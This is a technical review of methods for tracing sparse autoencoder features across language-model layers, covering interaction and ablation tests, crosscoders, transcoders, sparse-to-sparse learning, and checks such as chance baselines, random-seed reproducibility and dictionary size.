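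First, they measured how much the MLP block changes each target. They encoded the later stream with and without the MLP output, using the same SAE both times, and took the difference:

Δzₜ = zₜ(x + a + m) − zₜ(x + a)

In the example at the start of this section, Δzₜ is 6 − 0 = 6. Searching all triples would be far too large a task, so the search kept only the most active features on each token and ranked their combinations by |zₛ zᵤ Δzₜ|. This produced about 199 million candidates across 20 million tokens. Removing triples that occurred too rarely, along with some others, left 262,735.

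Next, they gave each triple an interaction score:

(E[zₜ | s, u] − E[zₜ | s] − E[zₜ | u] + E[zₜ]) / σₜ

Here E[zₜ | s, u] is the target's average activation on tokens where s and u are both active, E[zₜ | s] is the average where s is active, and E[zₜ] is the average over all tokens. The target's standard deviation is σₜ, and a small constant added to it prevents division by zero. The score is high if s and u together predict the target better than their separate effects would suggest.

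Suppose s and u are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other:

| Target's activation | E[zₜ given s and u] | E[zₜ given s] | E[zₜ given u] | E[zₜ] | Numerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if both are active, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 10 if u is active, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 for each one that is active | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first target depends on the combination, and only it has a positive score. But the score can miss a direct chain. If the MLP block writes u exactly when s is active, and u always activates the target, then all three conditional averages are 10. If the chain is active on 1% of tokens, the numerator is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0.1 = −9.9.

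Finally, Droste and colleagues tested the triples on 4 million tokens. Wherever s and u were both active, they removed u's contribution from the MLP output and encoded the changed stream. With z̃ₜ for the target's new activation, the ablation effect is

A = (E[zₜ | s, u] − E[z̃ₜ | s, u]) / σₜ

They counted an effect as strong if |A| was at least 2, meaning that removing u changed the target by at least two standard deviations. Dividing by σₜ keeps targets with large activations from dominating the results.

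Two standard deviations may be a small change for a sparse feature. Suppose the target in the opening example fires on one token in 400, always with an activation of 6. Its standard deviation over all tokens is then 0.3. Switching it off is a change of 20 standard deviations, and a drop from 6 to 5.4 is a change of two, which is enough to count as strong. The features in this experiment are about as sparse. With 100 of the 33,024 features active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 330.

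### Why high cosines are reliable but miss most effects

Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. These are the cases from the last section, and a cutoff of 0.7 misses 33,550 of them (88.0%) because the target's cosines with the state and update features are both lower. Yet when the cosine between update feature and target was at least 0.7, 70.2% of triples had a strong effect. Both figures can be true because so few triples have a high cosine:

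| Cosine of update feature and target | Strong effect | No strong effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 2,254 | 957 | 3,211 |
| Below 0.7 | 35,871 | 223,653 | 259,524 |
| All triples | 38,125 | 224,610 | 262,735 |

A triple with a high cosine is about five times as likely to have a strong effect as one with a low cosine (70.2% against 13.8%). But the high-cosine triples in the first row account for only 5.9% of all strong effects. Another 2,321 strong triples have a high cosine only between the state feature and the target, which brings the total share to 12.0%. Cosine matching misses the other 88.0%.

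Lowering the cutoff helps only a little. At 0.5, 66.2% of triples with a high update cosine still have strong effects, but they account for only about a tenth of the total. At 0.4, both cosines still fall below the cutoff in 62.1% of strong triples.

Removing update feature u changes the target's input by exactly zᵤ (r · dᵤ), where r is the target's encoder vector and dᵤ is u's decoder vector. So the effect depends on coupling, whereas decoder cosine compares dᵤ with the target's decoder vector. Droste and colleagues compared their triples only with decoder cosines. Coupling scores might recover many of the missing effects.

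A strong effect also doesn't prove that the state feature matters, because the test removes only u. If u activates the target t regardless of the state, any state feature that often occurs with u could form a strong triple with u and t. The same pair of u and t could therefore appear in many of the 38,125 triples.

In most strong triples, the cosine between the state feature and the target was close to zero. The state feature may instead act through the MLP block, which reads it and writes u. To test this, Droste and colleagues removed the state feature in the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of s and u. The update feature dropped by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of them, and the median drop was 40.6 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the state feature affects the update feature in these pairs, but the highest-ranked pairs are probably not typical.

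The 88.0% is also not an error rate for flow graphs, because the search covered only targets that the MLP block changes. It left out features that the stream merely carries over, where cosine matching should work best. The search also counted every update feature with a strong effect, while Laptev and colleagues look for only the nearest one. If ten update features contribute to a target, a method that returns only the most important one misses the other nine.

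### A weaker result in Gemma

Droste and colleagues repeated the experiment between layers 21 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B with public SAEs. They found 231,198 triples but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked. Of these, 12,139 had a strong effect, and both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of those. At a cutoff of 0.4, the figure was 18.9%, compared with 62.1% in Pythia.

Selecting the 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update feature and target instead recovered 68.2% of the strong triples, while selecting by the cosine between state feature and target recovered only 13.8%. In these layers of Gemma, comparing MLP features with the target is therefore a reasonable way to find what the block contributes. Comparing only the two residual streams, as one-to-one matching between layers usually does, would miss most of it.

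The Gemma test covers only the top of the ranking, so it does not show how many effects cosine matching misses overall. Droste and colleagues call their results preliminary and say the difference between the models could depend on size, layer, SAE type or how they selected candidates. They plan to test more layers and other scoring functions.

### From input features to output features

The link from state to update can also be studied without searching for triples. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on an MLP block's input and another on its output. They then computed the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output feature changes as each input feature changes:

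Jᵢⱼ = ∂zᵢ(output) / ∂zⱼ(input)

With 32 features active in each SAE, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries of the Jacobian matter on any token. The training objective penalises the sum of their absolute values, which encourages each output feature to depend on few input features. This penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries and made the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations only slightly worse. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in the same models with random weights, so some of the sparsity reflects what the models had learned.

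A derivative describes only small changes, but here it also predicted larger ones. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1, compared with a median activation of 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs, the change in the output feature nearly matched the Jacobian's prediction. That figure is less impressive if most of the Jacobian's entries are close to zero, since the prediction for those pairs is almost no change.

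It also doesn't rule out joint effects. Suppose an output feature equals the product of two input features, both with an activation of 2. Lowering either one by 1 reduces the output from 4 to 2, as the Jacobian predicts, but the size of the drop depends on the other feature. An output can therefore be linear in each input separately and still depend on how they combine. Such products may be common in gated MLP blocks, which multiply two values computed from the residual stream. Farnik and colleagues' implementation so far covers only ungated blocks.

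## Training features so that adjacent layers correspond

Most of the methods so far take separately trained dictionaries and look for pairs between them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, point out that chance differences between SAE training runs make this difficult. The alternative is to build the correspondence into the training. Five designs do this in different ways:

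| Design | A feature reads | A feature writes | Link between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | the stream at any one layer | the stream at the same layer | same direction in every layer |
| Crosscoder | several layers at once | the same layers, with a decoder vector for each | directions active on the same tokens |
| Transcoder | one MLP block's input | that block's output | only a fixed coupling between features |
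| Cross-layer transcoder | one MLP block's input | the outputs of that block and all later ones | several MLP outputs share a feature |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | the stream before a layer | the stream after it | features predict the next layer's features |

### One dictionary for all layers

The simplest design is a single SAE for the whole residual stream. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* treats the vector at each layer as a separate training example, so a token in a 24-layer model provides 24 examples. Each feature then has the same encoder and decoder vectors at every layer, so tracing it only requires checking which layers it is active in. *Group-SAE* (2024) shares an SAE within a group of layers instead, because nearby layers contain much of the same information.

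A shared SAE can represent a concept with the same single feature across layers only if the concept's direction stays the same. Suppose a concept has direction (1, 0) after layer 10 and (0.6, 0.8) after layer 11. A feature with decoder vector (1, 0) accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the second vector, so the SAE needs another feature for the rest. The concept then appears to change between the layers, although only its direction has rotated.

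### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets the direction differ between layers. It computes one set of activations for each token from all the layers together, then reconstructs every layer from it:

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁾ + b_enc), â⁽ˡ⁾ = W_dec⁽ˡ⁾ f + b_dec⁽ˡ⁾

Here a⁽ˡ⁾ is the model's activation vector at layer ℓ. In the example, a single feature could have decoder vector (1, 0) for layer 10 and (0.6, 0.8) for layer 11. The training minimises

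Σ_ℓ ‖a⁽ˡ⁾ − â⁽ˡ⁾‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ Σ_ℓ ‖wᵢ⁽ˡ⁾‖

where wᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is feature i's decoder vector for layer ℓ. The second term multiplies each activation by the total length of the feature's decoder vectors, so writing to an additional layer has a cost.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. It reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but needed about twice as much compute to match the SAEs' loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually before and after it. The features' decoder directions were more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still changed considerably, even across layers where the feature remained strong.

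In another experiment, features were computed from the residual stream before an MLP block and used to reconstruct both that stream and the block's output. Each feature had one decoder vector for each reconstruction, and the relative lengths of the two vectors formed three clusters: features of the stream only, features of the MLP output only, and features of both. In the shared features, the two vectors were only weakly aligned on average. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks pass on many features unchanged except for their direction. This might also explain some of the strong effects that Droste and colleagues found despite low decoder cosines.

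A feature with a decoder vector for every layer may not depend on every layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the relative change in each feature's activation. They divided the sum of these changes by the largest one to estimate how many layers the feature depends on. For example, if removing one layer lowers an activation by 80%, removing another lowers it by 40%, and removing any of the other six has no effect, the score is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. For crosscoders covering eight layers, the average score was about 2. The same ratio computed from the lengths of the decoder vectors was above 7, out of a maximum of 8.

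A feature with a low score may still be present in the other layers, because the residual stream carries information forward and reading one layer can be enough to predict what the others contain. But the activation then provides little independent evidence that the feature is present in those layers.

Demou and colleagues also found that standard crosscoders reconstructed activations less accurately than per-layer SAEs. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean squared error was 3.29 for the crosscoder and 1.58 for the SAEs. These results may differ from those of Lindsey and colleagues because of the number of features. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with SAEs that had the same total number of features, whereas a crosscoder as wide as each of eight SAEs has only an eighth of their total.

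To spread features over more layers, Demou and colleagues linked each feature's weights across layers and hid 5% of the layer inputs at random during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled the score. Hiding inputs favors features that depend on several layers, so the higher score is partly a result of how the features were trained. The version without hidden inputs did better on six classification tasks, with an average F1 score in Gemma-2-2B of 81.9, compared with 73.0 for the version with hidden inputs.

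### Transcoders

A transcoder covers a single MLP block and imitates its computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the block's input and ŷ approximates its output. The loss is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|, in which λ sets the weight given to sparsity.

Nothing in this loss connects one layer to another. The advantage of transcoders is that they make the connections easier to compute. Between an SAE feature before an MLP block and one after it lie thousands of neurons, whose combined effect depends on the input. A transcoder replaces these neurons. Ignoring normalisation and the paths through attention, feature i of one transcoder contributes

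zᵢ (wᵢ · r′ⱼ)

to the input of feature j in a later one. The dot product is the coupling score, which is the same for every text, and only zᵢ depends on the input. This convenience did not make the features harder to understand. In a blind comparison on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

More recently, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely the derivatives of six Gemma 3 transcoders matched those of the MLP blocks they imitate. In late layers, the features that resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of the agreement, and the neurons themselves matched the blocks' derivatives slightly better than the full transcoder did. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that most features of the transcoder they studied had no similar neuron. Both findings could be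 true if a minority of neuron-like features accounts for most of the agreement, though the studies also used different models. Matching transcoder features in late layers may therefore add little beyond matching neurons.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Several MLP blocks may build the same feature together, each adding part of it to the stream. Separate transcoders would list this feature once per block. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

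ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} W_dec⁽ᵐ→ˡ⁾ a⁽ᵐ⁾

Here a⁽ᵐ⁾ holds the activations of the features that read at layer m. If one of these features writes to the outputs of blocks 10 and 11, the transcoder represents the two blocks as contributing to the same feature. As with SAEs on the MLP output, this correspondence cannot be due to carry-over in the residual stream.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts, more than with per-layer transcoders. They excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little difference in performance between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders in a vision transformer.

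A good reconstruction can still misrepresent how the blocks work together. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small handmade network, described in detail in a forum post on the same work. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer compute the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. Removing that second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Yet a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

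The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. One feature with a decoder vector of length 1 for each of two layers has a concatenated length of √2 ≈ 1.41, while two features with one such vector each have a total length of 2. At equal activations, extending an early feature therefore adds less to the penalty than using a new one in the later layer. Summing the lengths of the separate vectors, as in the crosscoder loss, would remove this difference. But a commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

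Real models show signs of the same shortcut. In GPT-2 Small, layer 0 of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, features in layers 0 and 1 made nearly all of the contributions to the top prediction. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

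*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active features per token but lets training distribute them among the layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, this could make the shortcut easier, because later layers would have no minimum number of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original. They therefore changed features in the original model and compared the effects with their graphs' predictions. The effects generally agreed with the predictions in direction, with some deviations.

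### Sparse-to-sparse learning

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer, but train its features to predict the features of the next layer. Write hₜ for the stream before layer t. The encoder keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder predicts the stream after the layer:

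zₜ = TopK(W_enc,t hₜ + b_enc,t), ĥₜ₊₁ = W_dec,t zₜ + b_dec,t

The vector zₜ is the layer's sparse code. The prediction covers the entire layer, including attention and everything that the stream carries through.

Training has two phases. In the first, K is 64 and each dictionary except the last layer's minimises the squared prediction error, ‖ĥₜ₊₁ − hₜ₊₁‖². The last layer's dictionary minimises the KL divergence between the model's original output and the output computed from the prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another.

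In the second phase, K falls to 32 and training runs backwards from the last layer, which keeps its output loss. Once a layer is finished, its weights stay fixed and provide the target for the layer before it. The training passes the predicted stream through the next layer's encoder,

ẑₜ₊₁ = TopK(W_enc,t+1 ĥₜ₊₁ + b_enc,t+1)

and minimises ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², where zₜ₊₁ is the code of the actual stream. Suppose the actual code is (0, 3, 0, 1) and the predicted one is (0, 2.5, 1, 0). The loss is 0.25 for the slightly weak second feature and 2 for activating the third feature instead of the fourth. The second phase thus directly penalises predicting the wrong feature.

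To measure correspondence, Kaneko and colleagues start from M, the matrix of coupling scores between the two layers' features, with one column for each earlier feature. They take absolute values and divide each column by its sum, which gives the share pⱼᵢ of feature i's coupling that goes to feature j in the next layer. The Top-5 ratio is the total of the five largest shares, averaged over all earlier features. The effective rank is

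exp(−Σⱼ pⱼᵢ ln pⱼᵢ)

averaged in the same way. It equals n if a feature's coupling is spread evenly over n targets. For shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the Top-5 ratio is 0.95 and the effective rank is 4.17. A concentrated coupling has a high Top-5 ratio and a low effective rank.

The comparison covered eight language models, with five training runs per method. One of the competing methods, the end-to-end SAE, learns features that preserve the model's final output. Another, the shared encoder, uses the same encoder for every layer but separate decoders. The scores for GPT-2 Large were:

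| Method | Top-5 ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 13.21 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 21.89 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 24.11 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 26.79 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 30.21 |
| TopK SAE | 0.272 | 33.81 |
| Plain SAE | 0.231 | 45.09 |
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 51.19 |

Sparse-to-sparse learning had the best scores in all eight models. The shared encoder had the worst, although it makes features with the same number read the same direction in every layer. Sharing a number and an encoder evidently does not make the earlier feature write specifically to the later one.

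### What the correspondence scores can show

Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that these scores overlap with the training objective, so they treat them as a check that training had its intended effect, not as independent evidence of interpretability. The loss rewards an earlier code that reproduces the next one, and the scores are computed from the weights that do this.

One of their controls shows that the Top-5 ratio can be misleading. They trained a direct map from one code to the next, without passing through the residual stream. Its average Top-5 ratio was 0.766, compared with 0.537 for sparse-to-sparse learning. But a linear regression predicting the next layer's feature scores from the current layer's (before the TopK step) explained only 31% of the variance for the direct map, compared with 59% for sparse-to-sparse learning. Using the earlier stream unchanged as the prediction explained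 32%.

The 59% does not prove a deeper correspondence either. Feature scores before the TopK step are linear functions of the stream, so the regression measures how predictable the stream is along the directions the next encoder reads. Training may have favoured directions along which the stream changes little from layer to layer, and this carry-over would raise the percentage.

The Top-5 ratio also does not show whether different features have different targets. In fact, many of them must share one. Each dictionary has k = 16d features, where d is the number of coordinates in the stream. Suppose that every earlier feature had its own strongest target. Divide each column of M by the sum of its absolute values, reorder the rows to put the strongest entries on the diagonal, and flip columns where needed to make these entries positive. Call the result B and the sum of its diagonal s. Since all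 couplings pass through the stream, B has rank at most d, and so

s² ≤ d ‖B‖²

The absolute values in each column add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most the largest absolute value. This gives ‖B‖² ≤ s and therefore s ≤ d. The strongest target's average share could then be at most d/k = 1/16, or about 6%. But a Top-5 ratio of 0.545 requires an average share of at least 0.545/5, or about 11%.

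Some sharing is reasonable, since features can merge. It can also be an artefact of scale. Training gives all decoder vectors length 1 but does not constrain the length of encoder vectors, so a few long encoder vectors could dominate many columns. Kaneko and colleagues report neither the number of different targets nor the Top-5 ratio expected by chance.

A small test of whether coupled features share a meaning suggests that the strongest couplings are not just such artefacts. One language model described 50 features from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large and their strongest targets, and another judged whether each pair referred to the same concept. It judged that 72% of sparse-to-sparse pairs did, compared with 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs. One feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", could be clearly traced from layer 14 to layer 17. However, this test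 can't distinguish a feature that the layer transforms from one that the residual stream carries through.

### Does training reveal the correspondence or impose it?

The most informative comparison on this question starts two versions from the same first-phase dictionaries for GPT-2 Large. Both continued with the same data, sparsity and number of updates, but one kept predicting the next stream vector instead of the next sparse code:

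| Second-phase target | Unexplained variance of the next stream vector | Top-5 ratio | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream vector | 13.7% | 0.314 | 0.068 |
| Sparse code | 14.2% | 0.545 | 0.046 |

The two versions describe the stream almost equally well, yet one has a much higher Top-5 ratio. The degree of concentration therefore comes largely from the training objective and isn't evidence about GPT-2 itself, such as that each feature mainly affects five others. But the sparse target also preserved the model's output better, so it did more than rearrange the same information. Training may select, from several dictionaries that fit the model about equally well, one whose features are easier to follow.

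The output tests replace the stream after one layer with its prediction and run the rest of the model normally. Averaged over the eight models, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.048 for sparse-to-sparse learning and 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. This measure isn't entirely independent of training, since the last layer is trained to minimise the same divergence. For the ablation test, Kaneko and colleagues set the one, two, four or eight most active features to zero and measured how much the divergence increased. The average increase was 0.216 for sparse-to-sparse learning and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs.

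In GPT-2 Large, removing the features that the method makes most active had a larger effect (0.229) than removing other features of matched activation (0.151). The comparison matches activation because removing more of it could by itself cause a larger effect. The features that the method makes most active therefore seem to matter more for the output.

The features were also useful for steering. Kaneko and colleagues adjusted them to change the sentiment of generated text or improve answers to factual questions, and compared the methods at equal overall changes to the output. Sparse-to-sparse learning did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 Large, training the layers in backward order gave a sentiment score of 0.197, compared with 0.174 for forward order and 0.160 for random order.

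Pythia-160M was the main exception. End-to-end SAEs had a larger ablation effect there (0.179 against 0.168) and steered sentiment slightly better (0.158 against 0.152). The advantage of sparse-to-sparse learning on factual questions was not statistically significant. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that Pythia-160M may have too little capacity to predict the next code, but GPT-2 Small has fewer parameters and shows none of these exceptions. In Pythia-410M, end-to-end SAEs also preserved the output slightly better.

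The ablations show that the features carry information the model uses, but not that a particular feature turns into its strongest target. End-to-end SAEs do nearly as well on the output tests, though their couplings are far less concentrated, so a dictionary can preserve the output without a clear correspondence between layers. Testing the correspondence would require removing one earlier feature, running the model's own layer, and checking whether the predicted target changes more than other features do.

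## Checking that a match is real

An assignment solver returns a full set of pairs even when two layers have nothing in common. The checks in this section start with those that need the least compute, so that the early ones remove most false matches before we need to run the model many times.

### Start with chance

If no unit has a true partner, each still has a best candidate, and its score rises with the number of candidates. For vectors with random directions in d dimensions, cosines average 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The highest of n cosines lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, which gives

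best cosine by chance ≈ √(2 ln n / d)

For 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, a feature's best match by chance would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. The highest similarity among all 268 million pairs would be about 0.13. For Pearson correlations, the number of independent tokens replaces the number of dimensions in the calculation. With 5,120 neurons and 10,000 tokens, a neuron's best correlation by chance is about 0.04.

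Chance levels are higher in practice. The vectors in a layer tend to cluster in some directions, and if they vary mostly within 200 dimensions, the best cosine by chance rises to 0.31. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and often a sentence, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent tokens. If they contain only as much as 500 independent tokens, the best correlation by chance is 0.18.

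Sparse features can also correlate by chance. If each feature fires on 17 of 10,000 tokens, always with the same strength and independently of the others, then about six of 16,384 candidates will fire on at least two of the same tokens as a given feature. That is enough for a correlation of 0.12.

It is therefore better to measure the chance level than to calculate it. For activations, this can be done by pairing the earlier layer's values on each text with the later layer's values on a different text, then recomputing all the scores and solving the assignment again. Moving whole texts preserves the dependence between neighbouring tokens, which shuffling single tokens would destroy. If 99% of the shuffled matches score below 0.25, a score of 0.2 in the unshuffled data is not evidence that a match is real.

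A control for matches based on weights can replace the later layer's vectors with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance, since there are no tokens to shuffle. Both this control and token shuffling have to repeat the search for partners, because each match is the best of 16,384 candidates and scoring random pairs would only give the average score.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the decoder similarity of SAEs from different training runs with that of random dictionaries. When compute was limited, reconstruction error could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has features worth matching.

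It also helps to test the matching code on a pair of dictionaries for which the correct answer is known. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which studies SAEs for image models, did this with two altered copies of each SAE. The first copy had its features reordered and rescaled. The matching recovered the order, and in all 640 pairs tested, removing either feature had the same effect. The second copy kept its decoder vectors but had its encoder vectors shuffled among the features. Matching by decoders still found a cosine of 1 for every pair, but removing one feature never had the same effect as removing the other in any of the 640 pairs. For gated neurons, the copy should also include some sign flips, so that the test catches methods that ignore them.

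### Other text and another measure

A match based on activations should stay the same on different text. To test this, one can split the documents in half, match the layers on each half separately, and count the units that get the same partner both times. Units usually fail this test because they fire rarely or because two candidates have almost the same score.

Cao and colleagues prove that if sampling noise shifts every score by at most ε, the nearest neighbour cannot change as long as its lead over the second best is more than 2ε. For example, if the two closest candidates are at distances of 0.30 and 0.38, noise of up to 0.03 cannot reverse their order, but noise of 0.05 can. The difference between the scores on the two halves gives a rough estimate of the noise. A large lead protects only against noise, however, and the best candidate may still do something different from the neuron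 or feature it is matched to.

Matching by weights uses no text, so it would always pass this test, and a second measure is a more useful check. Neurons can be matched once by weights and once by activations, and SAE features once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two SAEs for the same MLP block. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 where they disagreed.

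Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder and decoder cosines to both be at least 0.7, because the two can agree on a pair that is still a poor match. Requiring both may be too strict between adjacent layers, since Balagansky and colleagues found that encoders matched poorly between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 even though decoders matched well. Some disagreements come from features that collapsed during training. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) removes these by excluding any feature whose own encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.1 or less.

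### Another random seed

The next check is on the dictionaries themselves. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. By the strict definition above, two of these SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

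Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. The overlap between SAEs fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and it rose with longer training. It was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle layers.

Features without a good match would not gain one under a different pairing rule. When Paulo and Belrose paired each feature with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, instead of using the Hungarian algorithm, the share of common features hardly changed. Most features had the same cosine similarity under both rules. Where a feature's nearest neighbour was closer than its assigned partner, that neighbour already belonged to another pair.

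In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often features reappear across SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted a feature as present in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's decoder vector. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than 42%, but the test is looser because it ignores the encoders, and the dictionaries were half the size.

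The result also depended on the type of SAE. These are the figures for three types with similar sparsity:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more reproducible SAEs reconstruct the stream less well, so there is no obvious best choice for matching.

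SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds learn partly different features, so some features would lack a partner in the next layer even if that layer changed nothing. Suppose two SAEs for layer 10 share only 42% of their features, and 35% of layer 10's features have a partner in layer 11. Then 65% lack a partner in layer 11, but 58% would lack one from the change of seed alone. Only the remaining 7 percentage points could reflect the layer itself. Every count of features that "appear" or "disappear" between layers needs to be compared with this same-layer baseline.

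Checking matches is most important in early layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally became more reproducible with depth, and that matches to the next layer in GPT-2 occurred mainly among reproducible features. Some of the poor matches that other studies report in early layers may therefore come from the SAEs. Training a second SAE for each layer and tracing only the features that both contain would remove many doubtful pairs. Leaving out the other features should lose little, since masking the irreproducible ones had only a small effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

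Using the same seed for every layer creates the opposite problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one seed. SAE Match was tested mainly on these SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed. Features with the same number in different layers would start with the same weights, and training on similar streams might move them in similar directions.

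Balagansky and colleagues found large errors when they left the features in their original order, so the shared initialization cannot explain every match, though it may explain some. One test would be to count the matched pairs whose features have the same index, since chance alone would produce only about one such pair in the whole dictionary. A stronger test would match a Gemma Scope SAE to an SAE for the next layer trained from a different seed.

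A feature that does not reappear in a second SAE may still lie in a subspace that both SAEs learn. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature in one has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in real SAEs, the irreproducible features of one run occupied much the same subspace as those of another. For such features, comparing subspaces makes more sense than looking for matching pairs.

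### Another dictionary size

One feature can also have several partners because two dictionaries divide the same information differently. Leask and colleagues tested this with SAEs of up to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature that improved the reconstruction contained information the smaller SAE lacked, while a feature that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. To avoid this duplication, they replaced the similar features in the smaller SAE with their counterparts from the larger one as a group.

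Some features of the smaller SAE split into more specific ones, as expected. But some features of the larger SAE resembled several features of the smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE's features combine the smaller one's. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active on a blue square. The penalty on active features favours the nine-feature solution, even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

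Matching by cosine similarity can easily miss a feature that combines several others. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, a feature that contains equal parts of both has a cosine of 0.71 with each. With three equal parts, the cosines fall to 0.58. Leask and colleagues found a feature for Einstein that breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". With a cutoff of 0.7, such a feature might appear to have no match, even though another dictionary represents every part of it.

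If the SAE for layer 10 has features for "blue" and "square" and the SAE for layer 11 has one for "blue square", layer 11 seems to have combined them. One should check this with a larger SAE for layer 10. If the larger SAE already has a feature for "blue square", the apparent change between layers may be due to the small size of the first SAE's dictionary.

Duplicates can look like splitting too. If a dictionary contains three nearly identical features, all three will match the same partner. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts duplicates by removing dead features and grouping the rest so that every pair within a group has a cosine similarity above a threshold. It repeats this at four thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, because a single cutoff can give a misleading count.

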